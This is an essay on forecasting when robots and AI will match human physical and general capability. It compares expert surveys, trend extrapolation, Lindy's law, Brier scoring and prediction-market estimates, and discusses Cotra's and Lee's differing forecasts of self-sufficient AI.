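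Half of the respondents estimated how likely an event was to happen by given years, and the other half estimated the years by which it would reach given probabilities. The two versions should give the same forecast. For machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first gave a 50% chance within 34 years and the second within 17. Changing the question from all tasks to all occupations made a larger difference, moving the 50% date from 2047 to 2116. A difference of 69 years between two such similar questions suggests that most respondents had no firm view of the date.

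Grace and colleagues suggest that people might think of physical manipulation when they imagine automating occupations, but not when they imagine automating tasks. If so, the 2116 date would be closer to a forecast about robots. The other answers don't fit this explanation very well. When respondents named an occupation that machines would be among the last to take over, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics, followed by science. Of the top five groups, only healthcare practitioners do largely hands-on work.

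### Hanson's question for veterans

The economist Robin Hanson thinks experts are more reliable about the past than the future. In *I Was Wrong*, he describes how he learned this from a bet he didn't take. In January 1991, Josh Storrs Hall offered him $100 against $50 that by 2010 a robotic system would be able to clean an ordinary house, which meant vacuuming, dusting and scrubbing the bathroom fixtures. Betting against Hall would make money on average if the chance of there being no such robot was more than one in three. Hanson put the chance of the robot somewhere between 20% and 80% and turned down the bet, which he would have won. He had only seven years of experience in AI and had preferred to talk to other young people, but later thought he should have asked senior researchers.

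His method is to ask people who have worked in one part of AI for about 20 years what percentage of the distance to human ability it has covered in that time, and whether progress has sped up. The answers he has reported were mostly 5% to 10%, with no acceleration. If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in 20 years and keeps the same pace, the number of years left is

20 × (1 − f)/f

For 10% this gives 180 years, and for 5% it gives 380.

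The method has the advantage that veterans have seen the progress they describe, but their answers go out of date. Hanson collected many of his before neural networks transformed speech recognition and translation, and specialists in those fields would soon have had to give much higher percentages. A field that covers half the distance in 20 years needs only 20 more by the same formula.

The same thing may be happening to robotics. Biswas says that progress with humanoids started "snowballing a couple of years ago", thanks to better hardware and to walking skills that robots learn in simulation. Suppose a specialist in manipulation says today that robots have covered 25% of the distance to human dexterity since 2006, including 15 percentage points since 2023. Hanson's formula gives 60 more years, but at the pace of the last three years, the remaining 75 points would take 15 years. We can't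 tell from the specialist's estimate which pace will last, so we still have to choose a trend. It is also unclear what 25% of the distance means, and two honest specialists could easily give figures that differ by a factor of two.

The surveys give little support to Hanson's suspicion of young researchers. In 2016 the typical respondent had a career of only six years, and 67% said progress had been faster in the second half of their career, while 10% said the first half. But more senior respondents didn't give later dates for human-level AI, and in 2023 time in the field again made no significant difference. Few respondents had 20 years of experience, so this isn't a full test. After the bet's deadline, Hanson also guessed that it would be at least two more decades before most US households left most of their cleaning to robots. That forecast still looks likely to be right, although one can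 reach it without his formula.

### Forecasts of different events

Current forecasts seem to disagree by nearly a century, partly because they are about different things:

| Forecaster | Event | When |
|---|---|---|
| Wang Xiaogang, Daxiao Robotics | A "ChatGPT moment" that brings mass adoption of humanoids | As little as 2 years from March 2026 |
| Shao Hao, Vivo | A similar breakthrough | About 10 years from March 2026 |
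| Sergey Levine, Physical Intelligence | A robot that runs a household by itself | Median of 5 years from September 2025 |
| Ajeya Cotra, METR | AI that can sustain and expand itself without any people | More likely than not within 10 years |
| Timothy B. Lee, Understanding AI | The same | Less than 10% within 20 years, median 50 years |
| AI researchers in 2023 | Machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2116 |

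CNA's *When will humanoid robots go mainstream?* reports that, at the Boao Forum in China, Wang expected simulation to supply much of the missing training data, while Shao doubted that companies could get enough of it cheaply. Even if Wang is right, a "ChatGPT moment" doesn't require human-level physical performance. ChatGPT became popular while still making many mistakes, and a clumsy but cheap robot might too. People also use the phrase loosely. Huang had already announced that "the ChatGPT moment for robotics is here" in a January press release, according to Fortune (2026).

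Cotra and Lee do disagree about the timing of a single event, self-sufficient AI, but it requires much more than the capable robots of the opening dispute. Both think weaker milestones would come earlier. Lee's long timeline includes 10 to 20 years between a working prototype with human abilities and at least 100 million affordable robots, so he could be right about self-sufficiency even if a robot matched human physical performance in the 2030s.

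Cotra's forecast can't easily be converted into one about robots either. She expects large increases in the general intelligence of AI, and she thinks superintelligent systems might skip conventional robots and design tiny, partly biological machines instead. Some of her probability is for that outcome. A forecaster who quotes her number to show that humanoids will be as capable as people by 2036, or a critic who quotes Lee's to show that they won't be, is using a number that was given for something else.

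### When experts are reliable

*How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examines 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from around 1950. More than a third of the predictors expected it 15 to 25 years from the time they were writing. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and also like older predictions that had already failed.

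To explain this, Armstrong and Sotala used psychological research showing that experts do best when they face similar problems repeatedly, get quick feedback and can break the problem into parts. Weather forecasters meet these conditions, since they find out the next day whether it rained. People who predict human-level AI meet hardly any of them. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress that mostly needs steady work from progress that needs a new insight, whose timing is much harder to predict.

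Robotics meets the conditions for trusting expert judgement on some questions. An engineer who predicts whether a gripper can hold a wet glass gets an answer the same afternoon. Moravec learned from customers that they would reject a robot that got stuck after one month of flawless work but forgive one that got stuck after six months. Suppliers can forecast how many gears or motors they will make because they can count factories and orders. These are all useful inputs to a forecast for 2035.

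The date on which robots will match people is a different kind of question. A roboticist who made a ten-year forecast and waited for the result before making another would complete only four in a 40-year career. The problem can be divided into hands, sensors, control and reliability, but these affect one another, and touch, at least, may need a new insight. Moravec divided his problem into parts and got the measurable part right, but his date was still wrong because of the part he couldn't measure.

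Short-term forecasts can also be wrong, as Benjie Holson's was for his first household challenges. But he found out within months and could adjust, and his harder second set has lasted better. Two sets of challenges are a short record, but roboticists would get better at forecasting this way if they regularly wrote down what they expected to see in the next year. Brooks's annual grading of his predictions serves the same purpose, though he would learn more from it if he gave probabilities.

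Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents have no known skill at forecasting, and that the framing effects are evidence against the accuracy of the answers. They still consider AI researchers among the people best placed to make an educated guess. They may be right, but their earlier paper cites a long study of political forecasts in which experts did worse than crude extrapolation. An expert who rejects a trend should therefore give a reason that other people can examine.

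### Interests on both sides

Both optimists and sceptics about robotics have commercial interests, though readers tend to notice those of the optimists. Nvidia sells chips for robots, and Wang Xiaogang chairs a robotics company. Hyundai wants to make up to 30,000 of its Atlas humanoids a year and plans to put them to work on simple factory tasks in 2028. Brooks, a sceptic, uses his scorecard to point out that the warehouse robots of his own company, Robust AI, work without remote operators. Moravec co-founded Seegrid, whose robots pull loads around warehouses. Discounting everyone with a financial interest would exclude most of the people who have made a robot work for a customer.

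Selection can distort expert opinion even when every expert is honest. A person who thinks useful humanoids are 50 years away won't start a company to build them, so the founders are mostly people who expect them soon. Cotra is interested in self-sufficient AI partly because an AI system would seem to need to be self-sufficient to drive humans extinct, and people who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to work on such questions. Lee formed his intuition by reporting on self-driving cars and sidewalk robots, two technologies that spread slowly. Many of Brooks's readers presumably come to him for scepticism.

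The surveys have their own selection problem, since most of the people asked didn't answer. In 2016 Grace and colleagues compared respondents with a sample of those who hadn't replied. The non-respondents had more citations and had been in the field longer, for an average of 11.1 years compared with 8.6 for respondents. Neither seniority nor citations predicted when respondents expected human-level AI, so these differences probably had little effect on that forecast.

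Statements that go against the speaker's interest are especially useful. Elon Musk wants to sell a humanoid, but he told investors that designing its hand and forearm was "an incredibly difficult engineering challenge." Shen Dou of Baidu told the Boao panel that robot bodies still have problems with stability, durability and dexterity. Although Biswas helps to run RoboCup, a robot football competition that will have only humanoid leagues from 2028, he says that humanoids are rarely the right choice for a job today. In the other direction, Holson admitted that he had underestimated robots. Huang, Musk and Brooks differ widely about how soon humanoids will be useful, but they all think that hands are among the hardest parts. Because these three have opposing interests, a forecaster can rely on that shared judgement more than on any of their dates.

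## How to combine trends and expert judgement in a forecast

A forecaster can justify a forecast of robot capability by giving each assumption behind it a number that other people can challenge, taking some numbers from trends and others from experts. This is possible even though nobody can prove that robots will keep improving until 2035, no existing trend in robot capability settles the question, and experts have a poor record of predicting dates.

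### Which methods have worked

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013) examined nine attributes of past forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon made a significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods were the most accurate and were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, which counts against Lee's view that things always take longer than people expect, at least as a rule for technology in general.

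*BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (New Space Economy, 2026) describes a related study that Carie Mullins led for the US Department of Defense in 2012. Her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. Forecasts based on numerical trends again did better than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. But the team could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would come true.

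These rankings are less reliable than they look. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) calls the random-guess comparisons in both studies unconvincing, and points out that such studies can't easily show why one method beat another, since nobody assigned the methods at random. People mostly extrapolate quantities that, unlike robot capability, have been measured for years, and these quantities may be easier to forecast.

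*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares expert and model-based forecasts of what six energy technologies would cost in 2019. Forecasts based on Moore's law and Wright's law were closer than the experts' forecasts, although every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models. These ranges are probably too narrow, because *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that experts are often seriously overconfident, with the true value falling outside their range too often.

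Talking about exponential growth doesn't make a forecast quantitative. Dan Luu, who graded the predictions of well-known futurists, gave Michio Kaku 3% for accuracy and noted that he relied on exponential progress in computers and biotechnology. But forecasts made decades ahead can still be accurate. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed a hundred innovations that two futurists had predicted in 1967. Fewer than half arrived by 2000, but about 80% of those in computing and communication did. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) reports that forecasts made in the 1990s about 2020 had an average accuracy of 0.76, as judged by experts.

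### An event that a stranger could judge

Many old forecasts are impossible to grade. Muehlhauser quotes one from 1964 that said automation would have advanced by 2000 "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". He asks how many services count as "many", and whether a machine that passes IQ tests but can do nothing else has a high IQ. A 1977 forecast said that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, which anyone can check against the statistics.

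Prediction markets need rules that strangers can apply, because money or reputation depends on them. Accrue's *Will Tesla release Optimus by...?* describes a market on whether Tesla would release a humanoid by 30 June 2026. A release counted only if the public could buy the robot, or at least pay a deposit, through an official Tesla channel. Demonstrations, factory use and free waiting lists did not count. According to Motor1's *Tesla Could Soon Start Taking Orders For Its Humanoid Robot*, Tesla still had not opened reservations that November, so the answer is no. These rules work well for a question about sales, but they don't require the robot to do anything useful.

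For human physical performance, the event might be that by 31 December 2035 one model of robot, without teleoperation, performs each of 50 listed tasks in 20 buildings it has never entered before. It would have to succeed in at least 95% of its attempts at each task and be at least as fast as the median of 20 adults. Critics who object to the 95% threshold or the list of tasks can say so now, before the outcome is judged.

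### The measure and the distance left

Besides defining the event to be forecast, the forecaster needs a measure of progress that robots won't max out before the event happens. Holson told Scientific American that his fifteen household challenges were partly a prediction of what robots would manage next, and robots completed most of them within months. A percentage score has the same problem because it can't go above 100%.

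Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way around this for general AI models. They assume that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and a model scores 50% when C equals D. They fitted this to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. When models master one benchmark, researchers can add a harder one with a higher D, and the old results stay on the same scale. C has no maximum, and for the best models it rose by about 0.55 a year.

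Robotics would need many more results before anyone could do the same. Ho and colleagues dropped every model with results on three benchmarks or fewer, which would probably exclude most robot models. People would also be hard to place on the scale, because a person who succeeds at every task would have an infinite C. The tests would need to include tasks that people sometimes fail or time limits that they sometimes miss.

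Until such a scale exists, a forecaster can estimate the distance separately for each part of the standard. If a robot takes ten times as long as a person, its speed must double 3.3 times to match. A robot that fails 59% of its attempts must halve its failure rate almost six times to reach 1%. Rivière and Denain also assessed how well robots adapt to new settings, which has no agreed unit. Robots match people only when they meet every part of the standard, so the forecast should use the part that will take longest.

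### A worked example

The numbers here are an illustration and not an estimate for real robots. Suppose that robots need five more doublings on the chosen measure, and that each doubling takes six months. If the trend continues unbroken from the end of 2026, they will get there in 2.5 years, in mid-2029. Suppose also that the trend is 3.4 years old, like robot foundation models. Lindy's law then gives the chance that it lasts long enough:

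3.4/(3.4 + 2.5) ≈ 58%

Sandberg and colleagues allow this kind of rule for estimating when growth will start to slow, provided that we know when it began, but they urge caution. The result depends heavily on both inputs:

| Doublings left | Time needed | Trend 1 year old | Trend 3.4 years old | Trend 10 years old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 years | 40% | 69% | 87% |
| 5 | 2.5 years | 29% | 58% | 80% |
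| 10 | 5 years | 17% | 40% | 67% |
| 18 | 9 years | 10% | 27% | 53% |

The bottom row is closest to the opening dispute, in which robots needed nine more years of steady progress. A forecaster who can't say whether robots need five or eighteen doublings should work on that estimate before refining anything else.

Suppose a roboticist expects a slowdown because developers are running out of tasks that robots can do with cameras alone. How much this should change the 58% depends on how much more often experts give such a reason before trends that break than before trends that last. Simply taking, say, 30% off the 58% would count some reasons twice, because Lindy's law already allows for trends to end for all sorts of reasons.

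A probability of about 58% means odds of 1.36 to 1 that the trend lasts. If experts give this kind of reason twice as often before a trend breaks as before it continues, the odds halve to 0.68 to 1, and the probability falls to 40%. If they give it equally often in both cases, the probability stays at 58%. Roboticists have complained about robot hands for decades, through fast progress and slow, so another complaint should change the forecast very little. A new and specific reason, such as a count of how many gears suppliers can make, should change it more. Reasons to expect a breakthrough work the same way in the other direction.

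### From one probability to a range of dates

The 58% is the chance that nothing changes, which is not the same as the chance that robots arrive by some date. A trend can break upwards, and a slowdown may only delay the result. To continue the illustration, suppose that when the trend breaks, there is a 25% chance that the doubling time falls to three months, a 50% chance that it rises to twelve months and a 25% chance that progress stops for good. Suppose also that the trend breaks only once. For a trend that is 3.4 years old, the chances of success by each date are then:

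| By the end of | 3 doublings left | 5 doublings left | 10 doublings left | 18 doublings left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 81% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2029 | 92% | 71% | 6% | 0% |
| 2031 | 92% | 89% | 55% | 6% |
| 2035 | 92% | 89% | 74% | 46% |

If five doublings remain, robots have an 89% chance of arriving by the end of 2031, far above the 58% chance that the trend continues unbroken until then. If eighteen remain, they have a 46% chance of arriving by the end of 2035, though the trend has only a 27% chance of lasting that long.

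A forecaster who thinks all four distances are equally likely can average the columns, which gives 22% by the end of 2028, 42% by 2029, 61% by 2031 and 75% by 2035, with a median in late 2031. These are the numbers to publish, along with the assumptions.

The split between the three kinds of break is a guess. Experts are a good source for a better estimate, since they seem to be better at predicting whether something will happen than when. If half of all breaks were permanent stalls and the other two kinds made up a quarter each, the 89% would fall to 79%. The table also treats the six-month doubling time as exactly known, so a real forecast should have a wider range.

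### How soon a slowdown would show

Forecasters can revise their estimates as new measurements arrive, but a slowdown takes time to show. Suppose the doubling time for a robot capability rises from six months to twelve. After a year, the capability has doubled once instead of twice, and the shortfall grows by one doubling each year. If a single measurement has a standard error of half a doubling, the shortfall takes a full year to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

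A good result soon after a suspected slowdown is therefore weak evidence that there was none. If the expected shortfall is z standard errors and the measurement lands exactly on the old trend, that result is e^(z²/2) times as likely without the slowdown as with it. Here is what this does to the view of someone who initially thought there was a 30% chance that progress had just slowed:

| Time since the suspected slowdown | Expected shortfall | Chance of a slowdown after an on-trend result |
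|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.5 standard errors | 27% |
| 6 months | 1 standard error | 21% |
| 12 months | 2 standard errors | 5% |
| 18 months | 3 standard errors | 0.5% |

The reassurance covers only a slowdown that began on that date. Another could begin the following week.

Milder slowdowns take longer to detect. If each doubling takes 30% longer, as in the OECD's "slows" scenario, the shortfall takes almost two years and two months to reach two standard errors. Measuring more often speeds up detection. With independent measurements every three months, a forecaster who knew when to start looking could pass that threshold for the original slowdown soon after nine months. But forecasters usually don't know when to start looking, and they are also unsure of the old rate, which makes detection slower.

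Ho and colleagues tested something similar with simulated AI models whose rate of progress suddenly doubled. With moderate noise, their method detected the change within two to three months when all the models sped up. Raising the noise from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The method also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. They tested only accelerations, and robotics has far fewer results to work with, so expecting to detect a slowdown in robot capability within three months would be very optimistic.

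### Averaging forecasts

Suppose the trend gives a 58% chance that the robots arrive and a roboticist gives 20%. The simplest way to pool the forecasts is to take the average, 39%. We can see why this is sensible by grading each forecast with the Brier score, which is its squared error, (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the robots arrive, the trend scores 0.18 and the roboticist 0.64, which average 0.41, while the pooled forecast scores 0.37. If they don't arrive, the two scores average 0.19 and the pooled forecast scores 0.15. Whenever the two forecasts differ, the pooled forecast's score is lower than the average of their scores by the square of half the difference between the forecasts.

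The average of the trend forecast and the expert forecast doesn't always beat the better of the two, so it is mainly useful when we can't tell which is better. If the trend has a much better record on similar questions, it should get more weight.

Averaging can also be too cautious. If two people start at 50% and each finds independent evidence that raises their probability to 80%, someone who knows both pieces of evidence should be at 94%. Robotics experts rarely have such independent evidence, because they watch the same demonstrations and read the same benchmark results. Many have also seen the trend and may already have taken it into account in their 20%. It is better to ask experts for their reasons and their probability before showing them any extrapolation.

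The evidence for combining trends with expert judgement is weaker than the method's popularity suggests. New Space Economy mentions a 2024 Center for Security and Emerging Technology paper that says combining data with human judgement is generally more successful, but that paper cites the Mullins study, so it isn't independent support. Much of the best research on forecasting comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, but according to Muehlhauser, most of its questions looked only one to six months ahead. Pooling is probably still a good idea for forecasts of 2035, mostly because averaging forecasts partly cancels errors that point in opposite directions.

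### Making forecasters accountable

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, the score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The expected score is lowest when p equals q, so exaggerating in either direction makes it worse. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. A company head who thinks the probability is 58% but announces 100% should expect a score of 0.42, compared with 0.24 for announcing 58%. Muehlhauser found that most long-range forecasts gave no probabilities, and that nobody seemed to have planned to check them.

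One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since something with a 58% chance will often fail to happen. Forecasters can start building a record long before 2035 by publishing a probability for every year and for smaller steps, such as the next BEHAVIOR result. New Space Economy suggests that anyone making a claim about 2040 should name the signs they expect by 2028, 2032 and 2036.

Forecasts can also change what happens. If gear makers read that a gear shortage will hold back humanoids, they may build more factories and prove the forecast wrong. Sandberg and colleagues regard such a failure as a success when the forecast was a warning. To keep the grading fair, a forecaster can give conditional probabilities, such as one if suppliers expand and another if they don't.

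### What forecasting platforms expect

On the forecasting site Metaculus people submit probabilities, and on Manifold they trade on the answers. Both have questions about robots:

| Question | Platform | Estimate | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose robot that learns tasks from video on sale for under $20,000 before 2030 | Metaculus | 74% | July 2026 |
| At least a million humanoids produced by 1 January 2028 | Manifold | 18% | June 2026 |
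| Reliable, general household robot before 2030 | Manifold | 49% | December 2025 |
| Reliable, general household robot | Metaculus | August 2032 (April 2029 to June 2038) | October 2025 |
| Tesla humanoids available to US consumers | Metaculus | May 2029 (July 2027 to June 2033) | October 2025 |
| Humanoids sold for household tasks before 2031 | Metaculus | 3.47 million | October 2025 |

The 2025 estimates predate GPT-6 Astra and the latest BEHAVIOR results, so they may have changed a lot since. The estimate in the first row, from Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning...*, was only 45% in October 2025. Some of the rise reflects cheaper robots and better learning. But forecasters also gave uncertainty about the resolution criteria as a reason for a higher probability, so they may partly be predicting lenient grading.

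The two platforms disagreed about household robots. Metaculus (2024) implies about a 30% chance of such a robot before 2030, if its ranges cover the middle half of the forecast, as they normally do. On Manifold, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* put the chance before 2030 at 67% in January 2025 and 49% that December. The two questions have different rules, and both leave a judge to decide what counts as "reliable". Without a better reason to prefer one, a forecaster could average the 30% and 49% to get about 40%.

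Accrue's *Eccentricity* includes a prediction market on whether a million humanoids will be built by a set deadline, which a simple extrapolation can help check. If manufacturers built 16,000 in 2025 and output doubles every six months, they will have built about 340,000 by the deadline. To reach a million, output would have to double roughly every four months. The market price therefore implies an 18% chance of growth well above an already very fast trend. Only 24 people had traded on that market, and Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) had 23 forecasters. Forecasts from such small crowds deserve about as much weight as those of a few informed individuals.

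Metaculus forecasters were more cautious about Tesla's robot than the company was. Motor1 reports that Elon Musk is aiming for late 2027, once engineers have fixed problems with the robot's AI, running time and electromechanical design. The forecasters' median date was about a year and a half later.

### What would change Cotra's and Lee's minds

Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners agree in advance on which observations would make them reconsider, and follow several imperfect signals instead of waiting for a perfect one. Cotra and Lee each named signs to look for over the next two or three years, although their forecasts are about self-sufficient AI.

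Cotra would like to see graphs of how robot hands are improving and how fast companies are building humanoids. She would also want to know whether $100 million could buy a great robot hand today. If it could, the obstacle would be cost, which tends to fall with production, rather than missing knowledge. If general-purpose robotics stagnated completely over the next couple of years, she would expect self-sufficient robots to arrive later. Avoiding complete stagnation is an easy test to pass, since success on BEHAVIOR's household tasks more than tripled in a year. She could set a stricter test by stating how much improvement she expects.

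Lee would expect self-sufficient AI sooner if the number of humanoids rose rapidly, or if they became more capable, cheaper and easier to repair faster than he expects. Repairs may be the most informative sign because they bear directly on his doubts about durability. Manufacturers could help resolve these doubts by publishing how many hours their robots work between breakdowns.

Cotra and Lee disagree about robots that aren't humanoid. Cotra wants someone to map every step of making chips and generating power, count the people each step needs, and track that number. She guesses that AI currently depends on tens of millions of people. If the number fell, she would take it as a sign of progress whatever the robots looked like. Lee expects specialised machines to keep needing people for part of the job, so rapid progress with few humanoids would confirm his view. If a chip factory replaced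 most of its staff with robot arms bolted to the floor, Cotra would count this in favour of her forecast, but Lee could say he had expected it. To test who is right, they would have to see whether the last few people in such factories also become unnecessary.
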